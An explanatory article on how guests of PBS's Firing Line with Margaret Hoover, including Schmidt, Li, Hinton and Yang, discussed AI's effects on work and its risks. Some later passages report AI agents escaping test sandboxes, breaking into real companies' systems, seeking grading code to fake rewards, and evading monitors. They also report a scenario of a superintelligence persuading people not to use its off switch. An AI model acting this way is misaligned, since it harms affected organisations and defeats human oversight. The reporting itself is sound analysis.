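# Artificial intelligence on Firing Line with Margaret Hoover

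## What is Firing Line, and which of its episodes deal with AI?

*Firing Line with Margaret Hoover* is a weekly interview programme that has run on PBS, the American public broadcaster, since June 2018. It revives *Firing Line*, which the conservative writer William F. Buckley Jr. hosted from 1966 to 1999. Most of the guests are politicians, legal scholars, historians and foreign-policy specialists, so artificial intelligence (AI) is an occasional subject. The guests who have spent a whole interview on AI are Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks.

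### From Buckley to Hoover

Buckley made 1,504 episodes in 33 years, the longest run of any public affairs show with a single host. The original series began as an hour-long show on commercial television and moved to PBS in 1971. Buckley took his time arguing with his guests, and from 1977 an "examiner", typically a liberal, asked more questions towards the end. The examiner's role ended in 1988, when Buckley had the programme cut to half an hour.

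Hoover kept the half-hour format. PBS's press page for *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover* lists the show on Fridays at 8:30 p.m. Eastern time. The broadcast version lasts just under 27 minutes and usually has one guest, though some episodes have two guests or are forums at Hofstra University. On its *Firing Line* page for viewers, PBS promises "a civil and engaging contest of ideas". The word "contest" slightly overstates the AI interviews, in which Hoover asks questions, the guest answers, and nobody in the studio argues the other side.

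Hoover, born in 1977, is a great-granddaughter of President Herbert Hoover. She worked in George W. Bush's White House and on his 2004 re-election campaign, then became a commentator on Fox News and later CNN. She is a Republican with libertarian views on social issues and a critic of Donald Trump. Her degree is in Spanish literature, but she also studied Mandarin and worked at a law firm in Taipei, which is useful background for her questions about China.

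### How Hoover questions her guests

Hoover's most common method is to read guests their own words and ask what they meant. In the half-hour programme transcribed in PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), she quotes Li five times. Some of these quotations only introduce a topic, but others draw out a more specific answer. For example, Hoover quotes Li's remark that governments should act on science rather than science fiction, and asks for an example of getting this wrong. Li names hyperbole, meaning both the claim that AI will end humanity and the claim that it can do no harm.

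Hoover also plays clips from the original series. According to TVmaze's *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*, the old footage is meant to recall long-standing arguments and show where time has "disproved or reinforced" them. Li watched a 1996 clip in which the essayist John Barlow declared the people of cyberspace free of anything the US Congress might impose. Hoover then said that policymakers at the time had failed to prepare for the harm the internet would do to privacy and democracy, and asked what that meant for AI. This was a leading question, since playing the clip made the case for regulation before Li had spoken. Li, whose outlook Hoover had earlier called idealistic, replied that she was a pragmatist and that any technology can harm people.

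Instead of using an examiner, Hoover presents guests with the views of absent opponents. She played Li a speech by Vice President JD Vance against "hand-wringing about safety", and quoted Pope Leo XIV, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Henry Kissinger. In 2026 she read Hinton one of Li's answers. A weakness of this method is that, without an examiner, only Hoover can object when a guest avoids the point, and she has so little time that she often moves on to the next question.

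### The episodes

AI counts here as the main subject of an interview if most of Hoover's questions are about it. It counts as one of several subjects if the guest answers a question about AI or China's technology, or if the published summary mentions AI. Andrew Yang's interview is a separate case because he was running for president on a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every adult, which he proposed because of automation.

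| Place of AI in the interview | Guest | First broadcast | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Eric Schmidt | 20 May 2022 | AI, its dangers and its uses |
| Main subject | Fei-Fei Li | 23 May 2025 | Human-centered AI, research funding, regulation |
| Main subject | Geoffrey Hinton | Autumn 2026, by 21 November | Superintelligence and the loss of human control |
| Reason for a policy | Andrew Yang | 20 September 2019 | Universal basic income |
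| One subject among several | Chris Coons | 5 September 2025 | China's efforts to reshape the world order |
| One subject among several | Audrey Tang | 10 October 2025 | Technology and democracy, Taiwan |
| One subject among several | Danny Meyer | Autumn 2026 | Restaurants, tipping, New York politics |
| One subject among several | Ken Chenault | Autumn 2026 | The midterm elections, his business career |

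Interviews with Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, also touch on technological rivalry with China. The dates for Coons and Tang come from TV Guide's *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover Season 9 Episodes*. Meyer, a restaurateur, and Chenault, who once ran American Express, are included based on one-line summaries from KEDT, a public station in South Texas. Meyer's summary lists AI in restaurants alongside tipping, Anthony Bourdain and the mayor of New York, so AI may have taken up very little of the conversation.

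Two other interviews were on related subjects but may not have covered AI. Dave Wiskus, who founded the streaming service Nebula, talked on 21 November 2025 about content moderation and people who make a living from online video. The futurist Ari Wallach discussed his PBS series *A Brief History of the Future* in 2024. TV Guide's summary of the Wiskus interview and PBS SoCal's one-line description of the Wallach interview do not mention AI.

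The table is a minimum, because a guest can spend five minutes on AI without it appearing in a one-sentence summary. A full count would require checking every transcript since 2018. National security guests, such as Condoleezza Rice, Senator Mark Warner and former congressman Will Hurd, are the most likely to have discussed AI in this way. PBS SoCal's *Firing Line* summarizes Rice's autumn 2024 interview as being about standing up to authoritarian states, a subject that could easily lead to AI. AI does not appear in the summaries of the summer 2026 broadcasts listed by WVIA, a Pennsylvania station, or in PBS's *Marjorie Taylor Greene* (2026), for the 28 August broadcast. For 2026, the table is least certain in August and early September.

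### Repeats and podcasts

PBS repeated the Li interview on 15 August 2025 under a new episode number. PBS SoCal's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025) lists it as both episode 21 and episode 33 of the 2025 season, so counting by episode number would count one interview twice. Dates are a safer guide, because episode numbers also differ between listings. TV Guide lists the 9 January 2026 interview with the former diplomat Elliott Abrams as episode 21 of season 9, while Streamline's *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover* lists it as episode 1 of the same season.

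The podcast is edited differently from the broadcast. It includes "bonus content you won't hear on TV", according to its own description as given in Liveradious' *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*. Audible lists the early 2026 podcast with the historian Jon Meacham at 37 minutes, about ten more than a broadcast. The Schmidt and Li podcasts are also much longer than the television versions, so a genuine remark from either may be missing from the PBS transcript.

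Hoover interviewed two constitutional scholars, Yuval Levin and Jeffrey Rosen, together on 1 May 2026. Streamline and TV Guide both describe a broadcast about the Declaration of Independence and the Constitution, so if the two men discussed AI and American democracy, they may have done so only in the podcast.

Keyword searches of the transcripts can miss relevant passages, because some transcripts are uncorrected captions. In PBS's *Audrey Tang* (2025), for example, the guest's name appears as "Audrey Tong", deepfakes as "defake messages" and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, at one point, as "DeepSea".

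### Audrey Tang on deepfakes and open models

Tang was a leader of the Sunflower Movement, whose supporters occupied Taiwan's parliament for three weeks in 2014 to protest a trade deal with Beijing. She later became the country's first minister of digital affairs. Most of her interview is about social media. Her main idea, which also applies to AI, is that software can highlight proposals that opposing camps both accept, rather than whatever makes people angriest.

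Tang's AI example is the flood of deepfake advertisements, with faked images or voices, that appeared on Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan in 2024. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, asking what it should do about deepfakes and the integrity of information online. It then chose 450 people who were statistically representative of the population, and they worked out proposals for laws. Tang told Hoover that deepfake ads were no longer a problem in 2025. She gave no figures, and her account does not distinguish the effect of the consultation from that of the laws, which a ministry might have drafted without it. Hoover instead asked whether this could work in a country of some 350 million people. Tang pointed to Engaged California, a state platform built on the Taiwanese model and first used after the Los Angeles wildfires. California is bigger than Taiwan, but a consultation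 about one state's fire recovery is much narrower in scope than national lawmaking.

In October 2025, Hoover cited an Australian study that ranked China ahead of the United States in nearly all fields of advanced technology, and asked Tang whether that complicated the democratic use of AI. Tang answered that the best open models, which anyone can download and adapt, still came from American companies. She also thought censorship handicapped the Chinese models. When she told DeepSeek's model to play a truth-seeking journalist and asked it about Tiananmen, it produced gibberish, including stray Japanese characters.

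Her more original point is that the authorities in Beijing have no easy way to censor an open model used inside China, or even to notice that someone is using it. They can see and block a connection to Wikipedia, but an open model can run on a phone or laptop with no connection. Getting the model onto the device still takes a download or a friend with a copy. Tang's own condition was that the model be trustworthy and not make things up about the society its users live in.

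### Geoffrey Hinton on superintelligence

The fullest published text of the Hinton interview is a Chinese translation of its main parts. The Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) published it on 21 November 2026 as *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* ("China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does"). KEDT lists the interview just before Chenault's and adds that Hinton discussed Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia.

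Hoover opened with Hinton's forthcoming book, *Smarter Than Us*, which begins with a letter from a mother whose teenage daughter could not sleep because of his warnings. Hinton said ordinary readers should demand regulation. He called American AI essentially unregulated and said the federal government's idea of letting the companies regulate themselves was absurd. He used to think superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, was ten or twenty years away. People inside the large companies now tell him it may be only a few years away, and that nobody knows how to control it.

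Hinton's case starts with how AI systems are made. Programmers tell ordinary software exactly what to do, but for a neural network they write only the procedure by which it learns from data, and they have a limited idea of what it has learned. Companies then train these networks to be as clever as possible and to pursue rewards single-mindedly. Hinton described a recent case in which AI agents escaped their restrictions, cooperated with one another and tried to break into another company's systems. They were looking for the code that graded their work, to change it and collect the reward without solving the problem properly. For now, researchers can read much of what such systems "think" because the systems reason mostly in English, but Hinton expects them to develop their own languages.

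He does not believe that people can stay in charge of something far more intelligent than themselves. He wants AI that cares about people, and his model is the mother and baby, where the more capable party looks after the weaker one. Hoover asked whether he really thought training could produce that. He said it was possible, but that hardly anyone was working on it. The comparison shows that such a relationship can exist, but not how to produce one in a machine.

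Hoover asked how a superintelligence would get from existing to destroying humanity. Hinton mentioned engineered viruses but thought it pointless to guess at particular routes, because if systems much smarter than people want to be rid of them, people lose. His argument depends heavily on the systems wanting to be rid of people, which the case of the cheating agents only partly supports. Those agents ignored rules that kept them from a reward, which is alarming but different from wanting to be rid of people.

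She also let him explain why an emergency off switch would not help. Someone has to hold the switch, he said, and a superintelligence would be far better than any human at talking that person out of using it. This assumes the AI can communicate with that person, and Hoover did not ask about preventing that contact.

Hoover read Hinton the answer Li gave in 2025, that making policy through the lens of hyperbole "is not very constructive to our society", and asked why Li was wrong. Hinton divided the debate into experts who had given up jobs at AI companies to warn the public, and people with a stake in those companies who say there is nothing to worry about. This doesn't answer Li's objection. She had told Hoover that AI can do harm and needs guardrails, and she was objecting to where lawmakers focus their attention. Hoover didn't challenge him and moved on to his idea of giving AI a maternal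 instinct.

Hoover had also asked Li about Pope Leo XIV, and Li had agreed with him about human dignity. Hinton admires the pope's work on controlling AI but rejects his view, set out in a recent encyclical, that AI systems experience nothing. Hinton holds that consciousness is a property of sufficiently complex computation and does not require a body made of living matter. As evidence, he said that AI researchers write in their papers that a model "became aware" it was being tested, and so credit it with consciousness whenever they are not doing philosophy. This is weak evidence, because a researcher can use "aware" to mean only that the model detected the test and changed its behaviour, and leave open whether it felt anything.

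## How do the guests expect AI to change work and everyday life?

Andrew Yang told Hoover in 2019 that automation was already pushing Americans out of work permanently, while Eric Schmidt told her in 2022 that there would be too few workers for the next thirty years. The evidence as of late 2026 falls between these forecasts. AI has not caused mass layoffs, but employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI can partly do. Schmidt and Fei-Fei Li had high hopes for AI as a helper in everyday life, though Schmidt also feared it would harm public debate.

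### Yang's case for $1,000 a month

Yang, an entrepreneur, was seeking the Democratic presidential nomination when he appeared in Firing Line's *Andrew Yang* (2019). He said Donald Trump won the 2016 election because automation had removed four million manufacturing jobs, in Michigan, Ohio and the other swing states Trump needed. According to Yang, almost half of the Midwestern workers who lost such jobs never worked again, and half of those filed for disability. He said the same forces were now closing shops and putting self-service kiosks into fast-food restaurants, and would next affect call centres, truck drivers and limousine drivers.

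Yang accepted that technology also creates jobs, but he argued that they go to different people, with different skills, in different places. In his example, a trucker in Nebraska who loses his job will not move to Seattle and become a web designer. Yang therefore wanted the government to pay every adult $1,000 a month, a universal basic income that he called the Freedom Dividend. His precedent was Alaska, which pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year out of oil money. He said technology is to America what oil is to Alaska. According to the captions of the Firing Line broadcast, he chose $1,000 a month because it comes close to the poverty line, which he put at about $12,800 a year.

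The first step in Yang's argument is the weakest. He blamed automation for all four million lost jobs, without separating out those lost when factories closed because of imports or a recession. He also used "automation" broadly, counting shop assistants who lose their jobs because an Amazon warehouse that uses robots puts their shop out of business. These problems do limited damage to the case for his policy, since a laid-off worker needs money whatever the cause, but they make the factories of the Midwest a poor guide to what AI will do.

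### What the dividend would cost

Hoover said she wanted to get down to "brass tacks", but she did not give Yang a total cost. According to the Federal Register (2020), 255,200,373 people aged 18 or over lived in the United States in July 2019. At $12,000 each, the gross cost would be about $3.06 trillion a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026) lists 269,763,509 adults for July 2025, which would raise the gross cost to about $3.24 trillion.

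Yang's main source of funding was a 10 percent value added tax (VAT), which businesses pay at each stage of production and largely pass on to consumers. In *Does Andrew Yang’s “Freedom Dividend” Proposal Add Up*, the economist Kyle Pomerleau estimated the cost of the whole plan with the Tax Foundation's model of the economy. He counted only the roughly 236 million adult citizens, so his gross cost is lower.

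| Item in Pomerleau's estimate | Billions of 2019 dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Freedom Dividend | −2,800 |
| 10 percent VAT | +952 |
| Social Security tax on all wages, with no upper limit | +129 |
| Carbon tax | +124 |
| Tax on financial transactions | +78 |
| Higher tax on capital gains | +7 |
| Savings on existing benefits | +151 |
| Revenue lost because the economy shrinks | −124 |
| Shortfall | about −1,482 |

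On its website, Yang's campaign expected the dividend to bring in another $800 billion to $900 billion a year by growing the economy. Pomerleau thought the plan was more likely to shrink the economy, because higher taxes would give people less reason to work. Even with the full $900 billion, Yang would be about $460 billion short every year. Pomerleau's own balanced version pays $750 a month and needs a 22 percent VAT.

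The gross figure exaggerates the burden, since most taxpayers would get the dividend too and many would receive their own money back, but the government would still have to raise the full amount. Hoover could have asked about this gap, because PBS's own news programme had covered it that same month, when Dan Cooney reported Pomerleau's main figures in *How would Andrew Yang give Americans $1,000 per month*. The Tax Foundation's later *Introduce a 10 Percent Value-Added Tax* estimates that such a tax would raise about $16.3 trillion over ten years, before any effect on growth. That would cover roughly half of the cost at the 2025 population.

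### Hoover's objections

People have feared machines since the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed them, and Hoover asked why this time should be different. She also mentioned the stable boys who lost out to the car and the cash machines that were expected to close banks. Yang replied with the trucker in Nebraska and the factory workers who never worked again. Later he said that the industrial revolution had been violent, with deadly riots, and that Americans had responded with labour unions and universal high school. He said the current transition would displace two to three times as many workers in less time, but didn't say whose projection that was. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the history comforting, but a rough transition only justifies temporary help. A permanent payment needs the stronger claim that many people will never return to work, and Yang's only evidence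 for that was the factory workers.

Hoover asked why Jeff Bezos should get the dividend of $1,000 a month. Yang said that Amazon would pay far more in tax than Bezos received, and that the cheque would remind him he was an American. Hoover pointed out that a VAT taxes consumption, not Amazon, and that it falls hardest on poorer people, who spend more of what they earn. Yang conceded that prices might go up "a smidgen" but said the dividend would leave about 94 percent of Americans with more buying power.

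The arithmetic mostly supports Yang. If shops passed on the entire tax, an adult would have to spend $120,000 a year before it cancelled out the dividend. The exception is among people with low incomes, because anyone who took the dividend would give up food stamps and similar benefits. People whose benefits were worth more than $1,000 a month would sensibly keep them, get no dividend and still pay the higher prices. A Tax Policy Center chapter, *Raising Revenue with a Progressive Value-Added Tax*, also pairs a VAT with a basic income, but it adjusts means-tested benefits for the rise in prices. Yang did not mention any such adjustment when he spoke to Hoover.

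Yang argued that competition would limit inflation, because a restaurant that raised its prices would lose customers to one that did not. This argument works for restaurants but less well for housing, where supply is slow to respond. Yang had just named housing as one of the three things driving inflation.

Yang gave his weakest answer to Hoover's last objection, which was about the value of work. She read a passage from his book saying that the people who would work less are mostly young mothers and teenagers, and asked about everyone else. Yang called this "the central challenge of our time", but he talked about the riots and unions of the industrial revolution and did not say where new jobs would come from. Earlier, when she asked about damage to gross domestic product (GDP), he had said that his wife's care of their two sons adds nothing to GDP, and that the country should measure health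 and childhood success instead. That is a fair complaint about GDP, but he had also told Hoover that suicides and drug overdoses surged where the factories closed. If losing work does that to people, $1,000 a month may not repair much of the harm.

### Milton Friedman and the campaign chatbot

Yang liked to cite the conservative economist Milton Friedman, who favoured a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a certain level. Hoover played a clip from the original series that Yang had tweeted. In it, Buckley asks Friedman whether he would insist on repealing other programmes at the same time. Friedman says he would oppose a negative income tax "simply piled on top" of existing welfare, and hopes it would eventually allow the country to abolish minimum wages, farm subsidies and public housing.

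Friedman is an awkward ally for Yang because he wanted a single payment as a way to shrink the welfare state, while Yang wanted people to choose between the dividend and some of their benefits. When Hoover asked why he wouldn't abolish Social Security and other programs to save money, Yang said you can't pull the rug out from under people. Yang would have been "thrilled" with a negative income tax, but he preferred the dividend because nobody would have to report their income or have a reason to understate it.

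Hoover also tested the chat function on Yang's campaign website. She said he had predicted that within months people would be unable to tell humans from robots. When her team asked the chatbot whether it was human, it requested an email address. When they asked whether it was a robot, it did not understand the question. Yang laughed and agreed that it was "definitely a robot". Asked how many jobs his campaign was displacing, he said it was "hiring like mad". The exchange was a fair test of his timing, since a program that could not follow a simple question was no threat to call centres in 2019.

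### Schmidt's shortage of workers

In Firing Line's *Eric Schmidt* (2022), Hoover asked whether AI should replace teachers. Schmidt said it would not, and that all the evidence pointed to more jobs for humans. When she returned to the subject later, he described a consensus among economists that for at least thirty years there will not be enough people to fill the jobs that exist. He attributed the shortage to ageing, saying that in many rich countries women have fewer than two children on average and voters do not want the immigration that would make up the difference.

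Hoover said that research from MIT, Oxford and McKinsey suggested AI would displace quite a number of jobs within the next decade. She did not name the studies. Schmidt replied, "So the jobs will be there, but the right people won't be there," and said people would need retraining.

Schmidt's view is close to what Yang had said about the trucker. Both men expected new jobs, but not ones that would suit the people who had lost the old ones. Schmidt thought training could solve this, while Yang, looking at the Midwest, thought that for many people it would not. *The Age of A.I.*, which Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, is closer to Yang's view than Schmidt's comments on the show were. Hoover quoted its line that societies must offer the displaced "alternative sources of income" and of fulfilment. Schmidt spoke only about fulfilment, which he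 thought would largely come from digital tools, and Hoover did not ask where the income would come from.

His demographic premise has held up. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025), people aged 65 and over rose from 12.4 percent of the population in 2004 to 18.0 percent in 2024. News4JAX's *65+ population steadily increasing across the country* (2025) reports that their number grew by 13.0 percent between 2020 and 2024, while the number of working-age adults grew by only 1.4 percent. The country has moved away from his solution. According to a Census Bureau release in the Iowa Data Center's *2025 Population estimates for the U.S. and States* (2026), population growth slowed sharply to 0.5 percent in a year, largely because of a historic fall in net immigration.

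### What has happened to jobs

Finding work has been getting harder for people in jobs that AI can do, whereas Schmidt's near-term prediction implies it should be getting easier. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, the Cleveland Fed economist Barış Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. These workers are taking longer to find new jobs, though they are not losing jobs any faster.

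The best-known research on this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, and names software engineering and customer service among the most exposed professions. Yang was therefore right about call centres, but his example of a new job, a web designer in Seattle, turned out to be a poor one because the work is close to software engineering.

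The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses data on millions of workers up to June 2026, found no evidence of job displacement across the whole economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap was mainly due to reduced hiring, and the declines were concentrated where AI replaces human tasks instead of assisting with them.

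Researchers still disagree about whether AI is responsible. Iscenko and Millet (2026), writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, pointed out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT launched. Employment would then have fallen even without AI, as people left and nobody replaced them. The Stanford economists accept that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and call their findings descriptive rather than causal. But the gap has widened steadily since August 2025, which a hiring freeze from 2022 does not explain well.

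Other studies find a smaller effect or none. The Dallas Fed reported in January 2026 that the link between AI exposure and falling employment appeared only among younger workers, and that the effect on overall unemployment was slight. In *Aggregate or Structural*, Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) called AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor" in the fall in the rate at which people find jobs. About half of that fall came from workers with less exposure. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a graduate who cannot get hired as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the payroll records of exposed occupations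 but is not unemployed.

In *1m+ missing jobs*, journalists Irwin and Brown (2026) reported on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

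These figures fit Schmidt's reply to Hoover better than his thirty-year forecast, which four years of data cannot settle. There are jobs, but not where many people are looking for them. His remedy, retraining, fits less well because it is for people whose skills have lost their value, and a 23-year-old who has never had a job needs someone to hire her. Yang's dividend would at least reach her, because it does not depend on having lost anything. But it would not give her experience, so the economist Gene Sperling, whom Irwin and Brown cite, wants to put full employment ahead of cash payments and use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

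In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) expects no lasting mass unemployment, but falling wages and costly moves for many affected workers. This seems the most reasonable reading at present, and it retains the point on which Yang and Schmidt agreed. Neither predicted that young office workers would be the first to struggle.

### Medicine, cars and the "digital second self"

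Schmidt expected AI's biggest successes to be in biology and medicine. He wanted doctors to stay in charge, with an AI system that scans everything and gives an assessment for them to consider. Hoover mentioned that AI had already detected breast cancer earlier than human doctors. If AI becomes the better judge in general, Schmidt's arrangement will be harder to defend, because a doctor who overrules the AI will often be wrong. Li had similar hopes in 2025, when she told Hoover that AI could help discover drugs and keep patients safer.

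He also supported self-driving cars, which do not get tired or drunk and, he said, see better than people do. Later in the interview, he said that AI was not yet good enough for life-critical decisions and that nobody should want it flying a plane. This seems to conflict with his support for self-driving cars, which constantly make life-critical decisions in traffic, but Hoover did not raise the point. The two views may be consistent if AI is compared with the people it would replace. By Hoover's figure, car accidents kill more than a million people a year, so a self-driving car can make mistakes and still improve on human drivers, while airline pilots leave far less room for improvement.

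Schmidt forecast a "digital second self", an assistant that would learn from its owner and remain under the owner's control. He thought it possible within about five years. Eventually it would watch its owner for life, then remain as a replica after the owner's death and perhaps keep learning.

### Filter bubbles and fabricated media

Earlier in the same interview, Schmidt had warned about nearly the same technology. He said AI that can target precisely what each person wants will put everyone in a "filter bubble" where they see only what most excites them, and that this leads only to bad outcomes. He explained that social media companies want revenue, which comes from attention, and that outrage holds attention best. An assistant that knows its owner intimately could exploit attention in the same way, far more effectively. Whether it does depends on whom it works for, and Schmidt assumed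 it would work for its owner.

Hoover asked Schmidt whether he, as the former head of Google, was criticizing his own industry. Schmidt said that 15 years earlier people like him had believed the answer to bad speech was more speech, but they had since learned otherwise. He defended free speech for humans, including Trump, whom he did not want platforms to remove. He objected to bots and algorithms that give one charismatic person an enormous voice.

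He worried more about fabricated media than about killer robots. He said it would become very difficult to distinguish what someone had photographed from what someone had doctored, and that it is hard to build a system to enforce truth because people have no uniform definition of it. Audrey Tang's account of deepfake advertisements in Taiwan shows that he was right about the fakes. But his explanation mixes up two problems. Whether a camera took a picture is a question of fact that can be answered without a theory of truth. Deciding what a platform should do about a misleading claim made by a real person is much harder, and detecting fakes does not help with that.

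### Children, schools and human agency

Schmidt argued that AI makes people better at what they do, giving the example of top chess and Go players, who improved once they had computers to help them. Hoover raised the opposite worry with Li in 2025, after Google announced that it would offer its Gemini chatbot to children with a warning that they might come across unsuitable content. She asked whether AI was ready for children. In the PBS transcript, Li answers that anyone who is learning should use AI as a tool. Hoover then interrupted to ask about cheating, and Li never answered the question about unsuitable content.

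If students rely on chatbots to write their papers, Li said, "it's the failure of education, not the failure of the students." She compared AI to a stove, which every child has to learn to use, even though letting them use it is frightening. The comparison leaves out why cheating is tempting. A careless student gets a finished essay and possibly a good mark from a chatbot, and the harm shows up much later, whereas a stove burns a careless child at once.

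Li predicted that AI, like a calculator or a computer, would make students who learn to use it responsibly "super powered." She gave no evidence for this. The comparison with a calculator also does not resolve Hoover's other worry, that chatbots keep children from learning to think for themselves, because a chatbot can do the whole assignment and not just the arithmetic.

Hoover's final question to Li came from an essay Kissinger published in 2018. Kissinger asked what will become of human consciousness if AI can explain the world better than people can, and societies no longer understand the world in terms that mean anything to them. Hoover asked whether people were in danger of losing something fundamental. Li said that people would lose their agency if they gave it up, whether to AI, authoritarianism or a harmful internet, and that they should not give it up.

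Kissinger, though, was asking about understanding. A hospital could leave every decision to its doctors and still have nobody who knew why the diagnosis they accepted was correct. People also sometimes give things up without deciding to. In 2022 Hoover quoted a passage from Schmidt's book with Kissinger that described people coming to rely on technology "slowly, almost passively", without noticing their dependence. Schmidt gave Google as an example, saying "we didn't realize we needed Google until we had it."

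## How dangerous do the guests think AI is, and what rules do they want?

Schmidt told Hoover in 2022 that the most general AI systems would need guarding like plutonium plants, but he was not very worried about losing control of such a system. Li told her in 2025 that lawmakers should stop listening to talk of extinction, leave research unrestricted and write rules for particular uses of AI. Both positions became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

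### From chess to general intelligence

In 1997, a computer that programmers had taught to play chess beat the champion Garry Kasparov. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, started with only the rules and became the strongest chess player in the world in four hours. Hoover asked Schmidt how a computer teaches itself. In the transcript, he names the method, reinforcement learning, but hardly explains it. The program plays against itself repeatedly, at first more or less at random, and adjusts to favor the kinds of moves that led to wins, so nobody has to tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

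Schmidt said the same technology had beaten the best Korean and Chinese Go players, in matches he attended. The program in those matches was AlphaGo, an earlier system that had also learned from human games. The mistake barely affects his point that the computer seemed to have found a new move in a game people had played for 2,500 years.

When AI plays chess or Go, people still decide what counts as winning. Schmidt defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can "fix its own objective function", meaning that it chooses its own goals. In the most extreme version, it could also write the code to achieve them. He doubted that AGI would resemble human intelligence, which biology limits. Even Vladimir Putin, his example of an evil opponent, has to eat and sleep and will die. A computer has none of these limits, and Schmidt said that if one went off in some inhuman direction, "we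 don't even know how to constrain that."

He gave no date for AGI. He predicted that the next five to ten years would bring very powerful conversational systems that would also make pictures and films. ChatGPT came out six months after the broadcast, so at least the conversational part of his forecast was too cautious.

### Plutonium plants and film plots

Schmidt expected the world to have few of these computers, because they would be expensive and difficult to build. They would be heavily guarded, with strict limits on who could use them. He imagined someone asking for a drug that would kill a million people "different from me". To prevent this, he wanted a second computer in front of the first, to check that only appropriate questions went in and only appropriate answers came out.

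Hoover reminded Schmidt that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned about AI, and that he had called Musk's warning "exactly wrong". She asked why he wasn't worried about machine intelligence becoming unstoppable. Schmidt called this a wonderful film plot. He said that if it ever came close to happening, so many people and "detective systems" would be watching that he was "not too worried". He was more worried about fabricated media.

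These positions are only partly consistent. Guards at a plutonium plant keep thieves out, but the AGI Schmidt describes would itself be a danger, and he had just said that nobody knew how to constrain it. His second computer might stop a dangerous answer, but an AI that sets its own goals and writes its own code can act without being asked a question.

Schmidt may have meant that the film plot will stay fiction because AGI is so obviously dangerous that people will guard it well. That is coherent, but it relies on safeguards that did not exist in 2022. In GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, another interview about his book, he complained that "no one is debating" how people will coexist with this kind of intelligence, which suggests that few people were watching it closely.

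His assumption that there would be few such computers also looks doubtful. Training the strongest models is still very expensive, but Audrey Tang pointed out to Hoover that an open model can run on a laptop, and guards at a data centre cannot control copies people have already downloaded.

### Did anyone notice?

Events in 2026 partly tested Schmidt's trust in watchers. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The case closely resembles the one Hinton described to Hoover. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which its models had gained access to real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The earliest dated from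 April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The search also missed an incident from January. Anthropic found this fourth case only in August, as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Records of all four incidents existed from the start, but for months nobody looked at them closely enough.

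These tests reflect better on the second computer Schmidt described than on his watchers. Anthropic's released models have classifiers, separate programs that screen for misuse, but the company switched them off in the tests to measure what the models could do on their own. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. A filter of the kind Schmidt described may therefore work quite well if it is left on.

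METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has assessed a scenario like his film plot, in which agents inside AI companies start a "rogue deployment" and run without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do this. Starting such a deployment is easier than keeping it going once security staff are looking for it.

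The companies' own monitoring has had gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise that found several new weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not checked this.

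Outside reviewers also depend on what a company lets them see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one.

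Access has improved since then. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over the risk analysis they published, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* ("Anthropic gives six people from the evaluator METR employee-like access"). The company can still remove confidential details, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish a disagreement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

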